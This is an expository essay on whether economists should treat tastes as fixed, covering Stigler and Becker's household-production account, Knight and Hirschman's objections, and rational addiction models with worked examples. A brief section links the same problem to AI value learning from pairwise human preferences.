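# Fixed or Formed Preferences: "De Gustibus" Assumptions in Economics and in AI Value Learning

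## What it means to take preferences as given

Economists explain most behaviour by prices, incomes and information. They take what people want as a starting point and usually don't ask where those wants came from. The practice takes its name from a Latin saying, *de gustibus non est disputandum*, "there is no disputing about tastes". Economists hold tastes fixed both to predict what people will do and to judge whether people are better or worse off, but accurate predictions do not show that those judgements are sound.

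Suppose a woman went to two concerts a year in her twenties, goes to six a year in her thirties, and says she has come to love music. Either a change in her taste or a growth in her skill as a listener could explain the extra concerts. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall gave the first explanation for a nearly identical case. Music lovers seemed to be an exception to his law of diminishing marginal utility, under which each further unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before. He replied that the law still holds because it allows no time for a person's character or tastes to change, whereas hearing good music strengthens the taste for it over time. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) quotes Marshall's passage but argues that the listener's taste stays the same while her skill grows, so that an hour of music yields more than it once did.

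### Preferences and the choices that reveal them

A preference is a person's ranking of options. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, surveys the conditions that economists place on this ranking. Some are part of what "preference" means, such as the condition that nobody can prefer A to B and B to A at the same time. Transitivity and completeness are more contentious. Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, which is demanding when the choice is complicated.

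If a ranking of finitely many options meets these conditions, it can be represented by a utility function *u*, which gives each option a number so that *u*(A) > *u*(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B, and *u*(A) = *u*(B) when she is indifferent between them. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all represents the same preferences. Maximising utility therefore means choosing the highest-ranked option available, and it implies nothing about selfishness or pleasure. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, allowed the people in economic theory to be pure egoists, altruists, ascetics or sensualists, though he thought mixtures much more likely.

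Economists cannot observe a person's preference ranking directly, so they infer it from her choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that much of even the most modern demand theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Wong quotes his claim that a theory of the consumer could rest on three postulates and still include everything in the earlier analysis. The central postulate of this approach, now known as revealed preference, requires choices to be consistent. If a person buys bundle *x* when she could have afforded bundle *y*, she must never buy *y* when she could have afforded *x*.

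The listener can break this rule without doing anything odd. Suppose concert tickets at first cost £15 and restaurant meals £20, and she buys two tickets and eight meals for £190. Six tickets and four meals would have cost £170, so her choice reveals that she prefers the bundle with more meals. Ten years later, tickets cost £20 and meals £15. She now buys six tickets and four meals for £180, although the old bundle would have cost £160. This choice reveals the opposite preference. Neither prices nor income can explain the change, since she spends less in total and buys more tickets even though they have become more expensive.

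An economist looking at these purchases may conclude that her ranking changed or that she chose inconsistently. The data can't be used to tell which, because, as Jacobs points out, testing whether preferences are stable requires assuming rationality, and vice versa. Stigler and Becker would conclude instead that the ranking covers the wrong things, because she cares about enjoying music and tickets are only an input to that.

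Here, *taste* means only the part of a preference that remains after accounting for prices, income, information and skill. The listener's preference between tickets and meals has changed. Whether her taste has changed depends on whether a trained ear counts as a skill or as part of what she likes, which people dispute. Jacobs calls the stability of preferences, strictly speaking, a matter of definition. When behaviour shifts, an economist can either say that the utility function changed or include in the function another variable that changed over the same period and say that the function itself stayed the same.

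Preferences are exogenous to a theory when the theory takes them as inputs without explaining them. They are endogenous when they depend on the choices, institutions or systems that the theory is about. For example, a listener's preferences are exogenous to a theory of ticket prices but endogenous to a theory of musical education. Exogenous preferences need not be constant.

### Three claims under one tag

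To show why, Robbins imagined a community of pleasure-seekers who turn to prayer after a visit from a Savonarola, the ascetic preacher of Renaissance Florence. The rent of vineyards falls and the rent of quarries for church masonry rises. The community's wants have changed completely, but the economist can trace every consequence without a new theory. Robbins left the question of why people value particular things to psychologists, or perhaps physiologists. Milton Friedman took a similar view in his textbook *Price Theory*. In a passage that Jacobs quotes, he called the habit of taking wants as fixed "primarily a case of division of labor". This is a modest claim about who studies what, but it has a drawback if economists never use the other disciplines' results. Basmann (1956), in *A Theory of Demand with Variable Consumer Preferences*, observed that demand theory still lacked a body of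 theorems about what people buy when their preferences change, whether on their own or through advertising.

A much stronger claim is that wants are not open to criticism. Stigler and Becker describe the traditional reading of "de gustibus" this way. One may criticise a man for satisfying his desires inefficiently, but the desires themselves are beyond argument. Applied to welfare, this supports consumer sovereignty, the view that people's own choices are the standard of how well off they are. The economist John Harsanyi defended a closely related view, the "principle of preference autonomy", which makes a person's own preferences the test of what is good for that person. De Vita's *Individual preferences and social justice* discusses this principle and rejects the moral theory built on it as defective.

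Robbins wanted to keep economics and ethics separate, and he did not claim, at least as part of economics, that whatever people choose is ethically good. He wrote that an economist may regard prostitution as conducive to no good in the ethical sense and still explain its prices with the ordinary tools. Mongin (2018) examined the arguments for this separation from neutrality and from Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is", and dismissed both as essentially unrelated to so strong a conclusion. He also found that the separation conflicted with the basic assumptions of the new welfare economics, the school that tried to assess policies without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

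Consumer sovereignty also requires stable tastes. Khalil, in the encyclopedia entry *Tastes*, explains why with the case of a monopolist who has taught consumers to like a product more when it comes in the monopolist's own container. Breaking up the monopoly lowers the price, which an economist would normally count as a gain to consumers. But they now miss the container, and may be worse off by the tastes they have acquired. There is no longer a fixed set of tastes by which to compare their welfare before and after. Economists recognised the general problem long ago, and Harsanyi (1953) devoted a paper to it, *Welfare economics of variable tastes*.

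Stigler and Becker themselves defend a different kind of claim, a hypothesis about the world. They propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and compare them to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they are there, will be there next year and are the same to all. This commits them to explaining widespread and persistent behaviour without the usual qualification, "tastes remaining the same". Robbins would leave a difference in tastes to the psychologist, but Stigler and Becker would keep looking for a hidden difference in price or income. In the listener's case they find one in her "consumption capital", the skill she has gained from past listening, which lowers her cost of producing enjoyment.

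In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, Becker applies the hypothesis to objects more basic than particular goods, such as health, prestige, sensual pleasure, benevolence and envy, which people produce from goods and their own time. The hypothesis sounds absurd when applied to oranges or opera, but two people may buy entirely different things in pursuit of the same prestige.

One can hold any of these claims without the others. A taste for arson could be fixed and still deserve condemnation. A believer in consumer sovereignty may think that tastes differ enormously between people, and may value markets for that reason. So evidence for one claim is not evidence for the rest. Even if the hypothesis of stable tastes predicted cigarette sales perfectly, smokers might or might not be well served by what they buy.

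### Knight's objection

Ten years before Robbins's book, the American economist Frank Knight asked in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation* (1922) whether wants can serve as data. He called them the most obstinately unknown of all the unknowns in economics. He drew on J. M. Clark, who had observed that economic activity produces the wants it is meant to satisfy, with one department of a firm creating desires for the goods that the others supply.

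Knight thought that critics who treated the growth of wants as a misfortune inflicted by salesmen had missed that growth is part of what a want is. He argued that an ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants". He thought people strive more for what they believe they ought to want than for what they would prefer without instruction. The educated argue themselves into tolerating all tastes as equal, while the man in the street thinks a person with the wrong tastes is contemptible. On this view, the listener who sits through difficult quartets may be trying to become someone who enjoys them. Stigler and Becker would describe the same evening as an investment in skill. The two accounts describe the same behaviour but differ on whether she has an aim that her present tastes do not contain.

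Knight presented this as a question of fact, but he supported it from common experience, not measurement. He still thought wants were stable enough for some economics. He wrote that factors that are constant over short periods must be treated as variables over longer ones, and in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* he noted that producers anticipate consumers' wants over ever longer periods of production, which implies that those wants are somewhat stable. His objection is strongest against consumer sovereignty. If people criticise their own wants, an economist who treats those wants as final is not simply accepting people's own judgment. The objection is weaker against the division of labour, because Robbins could take a wish for better wants as given, like any other valuation. But an economist who takes wants as given and only traces their effects will leave out any new wants that result.

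### The case for the assumption

The best reason to hold tastes fixed is that a change of taste can explain any behavior. If someone suddenly buys more oranges, one can always say that she has started to like oranges. Khalil calls such answers an intellectual retreat. He gives the example of cohabitation, which has lost its stigma in Western countries. One could explain this by saying that people there have become more humane, or by pointing to contraception, the welfare state and women's paid work, all of which lowered the risk or cost of pregnancy and so the drawbacks of living together unmarried. The second explanation is simpler because it assumes no change of taste, and researchers can check the causes it proposes in other countries and periods.

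Becker derives predictions about health in the same way. He assumes that people want a long life among other things, and give up some of it when living longer would mean sacrificing too much else. He therefore predicts that a higher wage should improve a person's health and increase their medical care, that ageing should worsen health and raise medical spending, and that more education should improve health and lower medical spending. Any of these predictions could have proved false, but he judged them all consistent with the available evidence. Friedman (1953) had a general reply to the complaint that real people are not like this. He argued that criticizing a theory's assumptions is largely beside the point unless the critic can show that a rival theory predicts better.

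A weakness of this approach, which its defenders partly concede, is that an economist who never allows tastes to change can always suppose an unseen cost or skill instead. Becker admits that supposing such costs completes the system in an "almost tautological" way, and likens them to the unobserved uses of energy that physicists may suppose in order to keep the law of conservation. Jacobs goes further, arguing that with a complicated enough utility function, stable preferences can accommodate any sequence of choices after the fact. How much the assumption constrains explanations therefore depends on how it is used. An explanation based on the listener's skill can be refuted if the economist can measure that skill separately, say by testing her ear. But if the only sign of her skill is that she goes to more concerts, the explanation has no advantage over saying that her taste changed.

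The remaining argument is moral and does not depend on prediction. Anyone who calls another person's wants defective needs a standard for judging them, and may be tempted to impose it. Treating tastes as private removes that temptation but, as Khalil notes, also leaves teachers and public figures no room to improve anyone's taste. Some economists look for a middle way. Khalil cites Harsanyi and Yew-Kwang Ng, who distinguish the preferences people actually have from those they would have if well informed. This lets one correct a person's mistakes without overruling their aims. The distinction works well for a woman who does not know that a concert is on, but it is less clear how to apply it to someone who does not care for chamber music today and would love it after five years of listening.

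### Value learning

Builders of AI systems face a practical version of the same problem, because they want a system to do what people want, and nobody can write that down in full. Value learning is the attempt to infer it from people's behaviour or feedback. In one common arrangement, people mark the better of two answers from a system, over many such pairs. The developers then fit a reward function, a rule for scoring answers, that scores the chosen answers higher, and they train the system to produce high-scoring answers.

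Much like Samuelson's, this inference moves from choices to a ranking, and it assumes the ranking stayed the same while the choices were made. It also assumes that people understood their options, which Jacobs, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, lists among the hidden assumptions of revealed preference. If a person's answers in March conflict with her answers in October, she may have changed her mind, made a mistake, or learned something, and the developer faces the same difficulty as the economist did with the concert tickets.

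Acting on inferred preferences adds a further difficulty, because it can change them. An economist who misreads a listener's preferences makes a poor forecast, but the listener goes on as before. A music service that learns from her choices also decides what she hears next. What she hears trains her ear and shapes her habits, which affects the later choices the service learns from. Her preferences may have been exogenous when the developers began to collect data, but once the service is running they depend partly on it.

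## How Stigler and Becker rewrite a change of taste as a change of price

Stigler and Becker treat getting enjoyment out of a concert as a kind of work that people can get better at, so they count a trained ear as a skill.

### Making enjoyment at home

Stigler and Becker start from a theory of the consumer that Becker and others had developed over the previous decade. In this theory, a household combines goods it buys with its members' time and skill to produce what Stigler and Becker call commodities. A home-cooked meal, for instance, takes groceries, an hour in the kitchen and some idea of how to cook. Only commodities enter the utility function, so the cook values the groceries for the meal they help produce.

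Nobody sells these commodities, so they have no market price. They have a shadow price instead, which is what it costs a person, in money and time, to produce one more unit. Two people who pay the same shop prices can face different shadow prices because one earns more per hour or cooks better. An evening at a concert is expensive for someone with a high wage, even if the ticket is free, because they could have spent the time earning.

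For music, Stigler and Becker write utility as *U*(*M*, *Z*), where *M* is music appreciation and *Z* is all other commodities. *U* stays the same throughout a person's life. *M* depends on the time she gives to music and on her music capital, *S*, the part of her consumption capital that helps her appreciate music. The more music capital she has, the more appreciation she gets from each hour. This capital comes from her education and from the music she has already appreciated.

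As she listens, her capital grows. An hour of listening then yields more appreciation, so each unit of appreciation takes less time and its shadow price falls. She responds to the lower price as anyone would, by consuming more, and her tastes stay the same.

### A worked example

Suppose appreciation equals hours of listening multiplied by skill, *M* = hours × *S*, and an hour costs a listener 20 in lost earnings. At first *S* = 1, so a unit of appreciation takes an hour and costs 20. After some years of concerts, *S* = 2, so a unit takes half an hour and costs 10.

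How much more she consumes depends on the elasticity of her demand, which measures how strongly the quantity responds to the price. Let her demand be *M* = (20/π)^ε, where π is the shadow price and ε the elasticity, so that she starts with one unit at a price of 20. If ε = 2, halving the price raises her appreciation from 1 unit to 4. Each hour now yields two units, so she listens for two hours instead of one. If ε = 1, her appreciation only doubles, and she still listens for one hour.

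Since π = 20/*S*, the algebra reduces to *M* = *S*^ε and hours = *S*^(ε−1). The table shows the results when *S* doubles and when it halves, with enjoyment and input each starting at one unit.

| Elasticity of demand | Enjoyment if *S* doubles | Input if *S* doubles | Enjoyment if *S* halves | Input if *S* halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

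Enjoyment always rises and falls with skill, but time spent listening may not. A listener with a demand elasticity of 0.5 enjoys music more as her ear improves, yet spends less time on it. So the number of concerts she attends is a poor guide to how much she enjoys music.

The example leaves out that listening today also builds her skill for later. In the full model, the shadow price is the cost of the time minus *A*, the value of the listening time she will save later because she listened now. *A* is positive for music and shrinks towards zero near the end of her life, when she has few years left to use the skill. A young listener therefore spends more time on music than her present enjoyment alone would justify. In old age her capital may shrink, since a large stock takes more effort to maintain and she has less reason to maintain it. Stigler and Becker therefore expect listening to grow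 with exposure more in the young than in the old.

### Addiction as a result of elasticity

Stigler and Becker apply the same reasoning to heroin, an input used to produce the commodity euphoria. Here, though, past euphoria reduces the capital that helps to produce more of it. They call an addiction harmful when past consumption lowers this capital, and they stress that they don't mean the user harms others or is unwise.

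If a dose costs 20 and *S* falls from 1 to 0.5 as the user becomes accustomed to the drug, the price of a unit of euphoria rises from 20 to 40. If his elasticity of demand is 0.5, his euphoria falls to about 0.71. Each dose now produces half as much euphoria, so he needs about 1.41 doses to reach that level, and his spending rises from 20 to about 28. An observer who sees only the doses would say that his taste for heroin has grown.

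Stigler and Becker claim that an addict's use grows with exposure *because* demand is inelastic, which reverses the usual explanation that addicts ignore the price because they are addicted. As the table shows, a user with an elasticity of 2 would halve his dose after the same loss of capital. Time spent on music, by contrast, grows with exposure only if demand for appreciation is elastic enough.

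Elasticity alone can't produce an addiction. If *S* stayed at 1, the user would take one dose forever, whatever his elasticity. The loss of capital starts the change, and the elasticity determines whether he responds by taking more or less. Stigler and Becker don't explain the elasticity itself, which is a sizeable gap in a theory that gives everyone the same tastes. They write that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

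Stigler and Becker conclude that a tax on a harmfully addictive good would mostly take money from addicts without reducing their use much, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one would mostly reduce consumption. They also assume that a user may foresee the loss of capital and take less heroin, or none, because of it. Becker and Kevin Murphy later developed this idea into the theory of rational addiction.

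### Custom and fashion

Stigler and Becker use the cost of making decisions to explain custom, which looks like a separate force that holds people to old ways when prices and incomes change. Suppose a shopper pays 100 for a good just after searching for the best price, a search costs her 8, and the price she pays rises by 1 per cent with each purchase until she searches again. Searching every time costs her 108 per purchase. Searching once every four purchases brings the average down to about 103.50, and no other interval is cheaper. Their general formula for the number of purchases between searches is √(2*C*/δ*p*), where *C* is the cost of a search, *p* the price and δ the rate at which the price rises. She therefore does best to go back to the same shop out of habit most of the time.

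Knowledge of how to live in a particular environment is also a kind of capital. When an economy develops quickly, older people hold on to customs that the young abandon. Stigler and Becker argue that this difference, usually explained by saying the young are more easily seduced by novelty, could arise even if young and old had identical preferences. An older person would have to write off skills that suited the old environment and has few years left to benefit from new ones.

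Fashion seems harder to reconcile with fixed tastes, since the fashionable thing changes from year to year. Here the commodity is social distinction, and people want it as much as ever when the clothes that confer it change. A person's distinction is the sum of what her surroundings give her and what she adds by her own efforts. When her neighbours buy new clothes her standing falls, and she has to spend more to recover it. A general rise in incomes should therefore raise her spending on fashion by more than a rise in her income alone. Stigler and Becker infer that rich countries will pay more attention to fashion than poor ones, even with the same tastes. They also expect fashion to concentrate in things that other people see and that wear out quickly, such as clothes, and to leave car pistons alone. (They treat advertising similarly, as something that lowers the shadow price of a commodity.)

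### Whether any behaviour could refute it

Stigler and Becker call their hypothesis "trivial" because accepting it merely means applying standard economic logic as widely as possible. They also call it a "demanding challenge" because economists who accept it cannot hand a difficult problem to psychologists by saying that tastes must have changed. They even doubt that people care less about the future simply because it is the future, because then people's taste for consumption in 1984 would keep rising as 1984 approached.

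Evidence can't refute advice about how to do research, but the advice can prove unproductive, and Stigler and Becker asked readers to judge theirs by its results. They also made the factual claim that assuming differences in taste had never illuminated any significant behaviour. Their first readers had doubts about the results. Freedman (2016), in *In Search of the Two-Handed Economist*, prints an April 1976 letter about the manuscript from the editor of the *American Economic Review*. He and the referee liked it, and he singled out the section on advertising. But the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to him to yield any hypotheses that could be refuted, even in concept.

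Later critics made the same point. Jacobs quotes Tyler Cowen, who saw no radical difference between assuming that listening changes the taste for music and assuming that it changes how well music produces relaxation. He also quotes Joel Sobel's complaint that the modeller can freely choose the levels of capital, the production functions and even the commodities.

A footnote in the published paper contains the best reply. Economists can estimate the elasticity of demand separately, from how people respond to changes in the price of the input, and then use it to tell harmful addictions from beneficial ones. In the example, if a person's use has grown, his capital must have risen if his elasticity is 2 and fallen if it is 0.5.

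This makes the distinction measurable, but it hardly tests the theory. Unless the elasticity is exactly 1, a rise or fall in capital can explain any growth in use. With drugs, economists could measure capital separately, since doctors can check whether the same dose has less effect than it used to. If a user with inelastic demand kept taking more while the same dose still had as much effect, the explanation would fail. Capital in music is harder to measure, because an ear test measures what a listener can hear, not how much she enjoys it.

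Purchases alone can't settle whether a taste or a price has changed, partly for a mathematical reason. Jacobs reports that Frans Spinnewyn (1981) studied models in which past consumption enters the utility function directly and people foresee its effects, and showed that redefining prices and initial wealth turns such a model into one with no habits in its utility function. Stigler and Becker's approach is formally equivalent to the transformed model. An economist who speaks of habits and one who speaks of shadow prices can therefore predict exactly the same purchases. Talking about prices has the advantage of directing attention to wages, training and age, which economists can measure.

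### Tastes mixed up with technology

Even a well-measured shadow price may depend on tastes. Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter raised this problem in *The Relevance of the Household Production Function and Its Implications for the Allocation of Time* (1975), two years before Stigler and Becker's paper. A shopper can treat a market price as given, whatever her tastes. A shadow price works the same way only if it depends solely on input prices and the household's technology, meaning what its members can make from a given amount of goods and time. Pollak and Wachter showed that this holds only in special cases, where the cost of a unit doesn't change with the amount produced and no activity produces two things that people care about at once.

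Cooking breaks the second condition. It produces both a meal and an hour spent cooking, which some people enjoy and others hate. If two men have the same wage, kitchen and skill, but only one enjoys cooking, he gives up less to make a meal, so his meals have a lower shadow price. An economist who explained his home cooking by this lower price would still be explaining it by his taste.

Stigler and Becker's own model has the same difficulty. In a footnote they describe their analysis of addiction as in some ways a special case of joint production, and listening does produce both enjoyment now and skill for later. The value of that skill depends on how much the listener will want to listen in future, and so on her tastes. The worked example avoids the difficulty only because it leaves *A* out.

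A defender can answer that this is a measurement problem. An economist who observes what a household produces, as well as what it buys and how it spends its time, can try to estimate tastes and technology together. This seems feasible for meals or a clean house, but economists cannot count units of appreciation or prestige, and they have made little use of commodity shadow prices in empirical work.

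Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, concedes that whether one attributes a difference in behaviour to unobserved technology or to unobserved tastes may be "mere semantics" for prediction. But he adds that the attribution can change the conclusion about whether a policy makes people better off.

### Changing one's mind about what to want

In *Against Parsimony* (1984), Albert Hirschman objected to explaining so much with so little. He argued that people can reflect on their wants and form preferences about them, which he called metapreferences, and that they sometimes change their behaviour to match. He distinguished these changes in values, which people argue about with others and with themselves, from impulsive changes that they don't argue about, such as switching from apples to pears.

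Suppose the listener begins to suspect that she goes to concerts mainly to be seen there, decides that this is a poor reason, and stops going. In Stigler and Becker's scheme, prestige has a fixed place in her utility function. They can say that concerts have stopped producing prestige, or that she has found a cheaper source of it, but not that she now cares less about prestige.

Their best reply is that reflection often uncovers facts. She may have realised that nobody was impressed, or that the evenings took time away from her children, whom she had always valued. The reply is weaker if she learned nothing about the consequences. The economist would then have to add another commodity, such as self-respect, and suppose that its price had changed. The only evidence for this would be that she stayed at home.

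*"Good and Bad" (not "Good or Bad")* (2016), an article on Hirschman as a behavioural economist, finds that growing experimental evidence broadly supports many of his complications, including the idea that people change their preferences on reflection. A defender of fixed tastes could still ask whether the subjects had come to want something else or had merely noticed a mistake.

Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, makes that question more precise. He examines the claim that fixed, universal tastes and the maximisation of expected utility together provide a general framework for explaining behaviour. In the model he calls classical conditioning, a person's preferences change only because of new information, while her fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also allows her prior beliefs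 to change. Generalised conditioning allows her fundamental desires to change as well.

Suppose the listener values a good concert at 10, a bad one at 0 and a dinner at 5. She thinks tonight's concert has a 40 per cent chance of being good, so its expected value is 4 and she chooses dinner. A favourable review raises the chance to 80 per cent and the expected value to 8, so she goes to the concert. Classical conditioning covers this case. If she had also come to trust reviewers more, the explanation would need Jeffrey conditioning. But she might instead have read no review and come to value a good concert at 15. The expected value would then be 6, and she would again choose the concert. Only generalised conditioning covers that change, so the thesis is not general if any real changes of preference are like this.

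Becker's defenders can reply that generalised conditioning explains more because it lets an economist adjust beliefs and desires together, and so fit the listener's choice in many ways. That is a good reason to try the more restrictive models first, though it does not make them true. Asking people what they expect before they choose would help to distinguish changes in belief from changes in desire. If the listener still gives the concert a 40 per cent chance, her beliefs about it do not explain why she went.

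### Fixing something other than tastes

Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice don't allow genuine preference change. In these models, people may revise what they want to do when they learn more about the consequences, but not how they rank the consequences themselves. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) let that ranking depend on which properties of the options are "motivationally salient", meaning that they motivate the person at the time. Stigler and Becker keep a utility function over commodities fixed, while Dietrich and List keep fixed a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties.

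They illustrate this with cakes that can be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The person's weighing relation ranks both properties together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. When both properties are salient, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet, unhealthy one. When only sweetness is salient, her preference between these two cakes reverses, although the weighing relation has not changed. When neither property is salient, she is indifferent between all the cakes.

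Stigler and Becker would look for a change in what the cakes cost her. That approach works well for another of Dietrich and List's examples, a person who cares about rich food until he gets gallstones and then considers only whether food is healthy. His illness plausibly raised the cost of eating butter. The approach works less well for someone who passes a poster about healthy eating, learns nothing from it and buys a different cake. Dietrich and List can describe her change of choice without inventing a hidden price.

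But salience is no easier to observe than music capital, and Dietrich and List acknowledge the objection that such a flexible account may be unfalsifiable. Their axioms provide a partial answer. If two options have the same salient properties, the person must be indifferent between them. If a property that neither option has becomes salient, her preference between the two must not change. A researcher who could control what people attend to, for example by labelling some cakes, could test both conditions.

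Becker later moved towards saying openly that preferences change. In 1976 he had listed stable preferences, maximising behaviour and market equilibrium as the three foundations of the economic approach. *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) uses an extended utility function, which depends on the goods a person consumes now and on her stocks of personal and social capital. Personal capital contains the effects of her own past consumption and experience, and social capital contains the influence of the people around her. The extended function stays fixed, but her preferences over goods alone change as these stocks grow and shrink.

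The music example already has this structure. Suppose an hour of music gives the listener a utility of *S* and an hour at a restaurant gives her 1.5. With *S* = 1 she prefers the restaurant, and with *S* = 2 she prefers the music, though the formula is the same. Pollak, a long-standing critic of the 1977 position, describes Becker's later work as rejecting stable preferences. That is true of the listener's preferences between music and restaurants, which now depend partly on her own past and the people around her. Becker could still maintain that the function behind those preferences had never changed.

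## Habit and addiction as effects of past consumption

Economists can ask whether people anticipate forming a habit, whether or not the habit counts as a change of taste. A smoker who knows that this year's cigarettes will make her want more next year has to consider that when deciding how much to smoke now. A smoker who never thinks about it will behave differently, and the difference can show up in cigarette sales.

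### Habits that people don't foresee

Pollak (1970), in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions*, modelled a consumer whose past purchases affect what she wants now, but who ignores how today's purchases will affect what she wants later. In a common version of the model, she feels she needs at least some fraction of what she consumed last time. After buying that minimum, she divides the rest of her money between goods in fixed proportions.

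Suppose a smoker spends 100 a week. She treats five-eighths of last week's packs as a necessity, buys those first, and spends a fifth of the remaining money on more packs. If *p* is the price of a pack, her purchases in week *t* are

*c*(*t*) = 0.5*c*(*t*−1) + 20/*p*.

At a price of 10, someone who has never smoked buys 2 packs in the first week, 3 in the second and 3.5 in the third, and eventually settles at 4. If the price then doubles, she cuts down to 3 packs a week at once and gradually to 2 as her minimum shrinks, so her long-run response is twice her immediate one. If the government announces the price rise a month ahead, she keeps buying 4 packs a week until it takes effect.

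### Habits that people foresee

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, gave the consumer foresight. Their model has two main equations:

*u*(*t*) = *u*[*y*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *S*(*t*)]

d*S*/d*t* = *c*(*t*) − δ*S*(*t*)

Utility at any moment depends on the addictive good *c*, on everything else *y*, and on *S*, the stock of consumption capital. The stock grows with consumption and decays at the rate δ as the effects of past use wear off. In the full model, people can also spend money to change the stock faster, and the stock can affect their earnings. When the addiction is harmful, a larger stock lowers utility. The stock still grows with use in this case, unlike the capital in Stigler and Becker's heroin example.

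The consumer chooses a plan for her whole life that maximises the sum of these utilities, discounting the future at a rate σ. For her, the full price of a cigarette is therefore the shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do her later. "Rational" means only that she follows a consistent plan, and Becker and Murphy allow her to discount the future as heavily as she likes.

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. For that to happen, past use must raise the value of present use. If past smoking only damaged her lungs, she would have a reason to smoke less, since further damage would hurt her more. She smokes more only if past smoking also makes the next cigarette worth more to her, for instance because it relieves a craving that a non-smoker doesn't have.

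Even that is not enough, because a foresighted smoker weighs the stronger craving against the rising cost of giving in to it. Let *g* be the amount by which each unit of stock raises the value of one more cigarette, and *k* the rate at which the harm from an additional unit of stock increases as the stock grows. In the simplest version of the model, she is potentially addicted only if

(σ + 2δ)*g* > *k*.

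People who care little about the future have a higher σ, which makes the condition easier to meet, so Becker and Murphy expect them to be more prone to harmful addictions.

The strength of the effect also determines whether a habit settles down. Suppose σ, δ and *k* all equal 0.5, and each cigarette is worth one unit less than the one before. The algebra then gives these ranges:

| Value of *g* | Behaviour |
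|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Past use does not raise present use |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | A habit forms and settles at a steady level |
| 0.67 to 0.71 | The steady level is unstable |
| Above 0.71 | Consumption jumps at a critical stock |

When a steady level is unstable, a small move away from it in either direction grows. With *g* = 0.7, suppose the steady level is a stock of 10, where 5 units wear off each period and 5 units of consumption replace them. If the stock is 11, 5.5 units wear off but the smoker consumes about 5.64, so her stock keeps growing. If it is 9, 4.5 units wear off but she consumes only about 4.36, so it shrinks until she gives up altogether. In a slightly more complicated version of the model, the growing habit eventually levels off at a higher, stable level. Becker and Murphy use the unstable level to explain why few people smoke only a little, and how a temporary event can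 have a lasting effect. A soldier who takes heroin under the stress of war may return home with a stock above the unstable level, although they note that most addicted Vietnam veterans stopped.

Above the last threshold, it no longer makes sense for her to plan on smoking moderately. If she will smoke heavily later, it makes sense to smoke heavily now; otherwise, it makes sense to smoke little or not at all. A small rise in price can move her from the first plan to the second, so that she stops at once instead of cutting down. Becker and Murphy conclude that quitting "cold turkey" requires no weakness of will, since she accepts a large loss now for a larger gain later.

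Becker and Murphy need two stocks that decay at different speeds to explain binges, because instability alone does not produce them. In their example, eating increases both the desire to eat, which fades quickly, and body weight, which falls slowly and makes further eating less attractive. The desire rises faster at first, so the person overeats. As her weight catches up, she eats less and the desire fades. The desire stays low until she has lost enough weight to start overeating again.

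The model does not easily explain regret. Many smokers say they want to stop but can't. Becker and Murphy compare them to single people who say they want to marry but can't, and take both to mean that the person will act once the benefits sufficiently exceed the costs. This may describe someone still looking for a tolerable way to quit, but it does not fit a smoker who pays for a clinic each January and, against her own plan, smokes again each February.

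### Why an announced price rise is a test

Two smokers can behave identically until someone announces a price rise. Suppose smoking *c*₁ packs this year is worth 10*c*₁ − *c*₁²/2, and smoking *c*₂ packs next year is worth 10*c*₂ − *c*₂²/2 + 0.5*c*₁*c*₂ − 4.5*c*₁. The last two terms are the effects of this year's smoking, which makes next year's packs more enjoyable but also does harm. A pack costs 4 in both years.

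The smoker without foresight buys 6 packs this year, stopping when another is worth only 4 to her. Next year, her habit leads her to buy 9. The foresighted smoker also counts the 4.5 of harm from each of this year's packs, but each one also adds 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 to her enjoyment of the 9 packs she will smoke next year. The harm and the added enjoyment cancel out, so she also buys 6 packs this year and 9 next year.

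Now the government announces that a pack will cost 7 next year. The first smoker still buys 6 packs this year, and buys 6 next year. The foresighted smoker realises she will smoke less next year, so this year's packs will add less to her enjoyment then but do just as much harm. She buys 4 packs this year and 5 next year. Becker and Murphy regard this response to future prices as a major way to tell the two kinds of consumer apart.

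### The cigarette test

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, put the theory to this test. In its simplest form, where the effects of smoking last one year, their equation is

*C*(*t*) = *a* + *bC*(*t*−1) + *fC*(*t*+1) − *dP*(*t*),

where *C* is cigarette consumption and *P* the price. A positive *b* indicates habit. A positive *f* indicates foresight, since people who expect to smoke more next year have more reason to smoke now, and the ratio *f*/*b* should equal the factor by which they discount a year's delay. Next year's smoking depends partly on this year's, so researchers usually use past and future prices to isolate the part that doesn't.

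Becker and colleagues found that people tended to smoke more in the present when past or future cigarette prices were lower. The long-run price elasticity was almost twice the short-run elasticity, so a tax rise would bring in considerably less extra revenue in the long run than at first. In 1988 Becker and Murphy had reported a long-run elasticity of about 0.6 from an early version of this work, which means a permanent 10 per cent price rise would eventually cut smoking by about 6 per cent.

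The case for foresight depends on how consumption responds to future prices. The gap between the two elasticities does not show foresight, because the smoker in the Pollak example has the same gap and never looks ahead.

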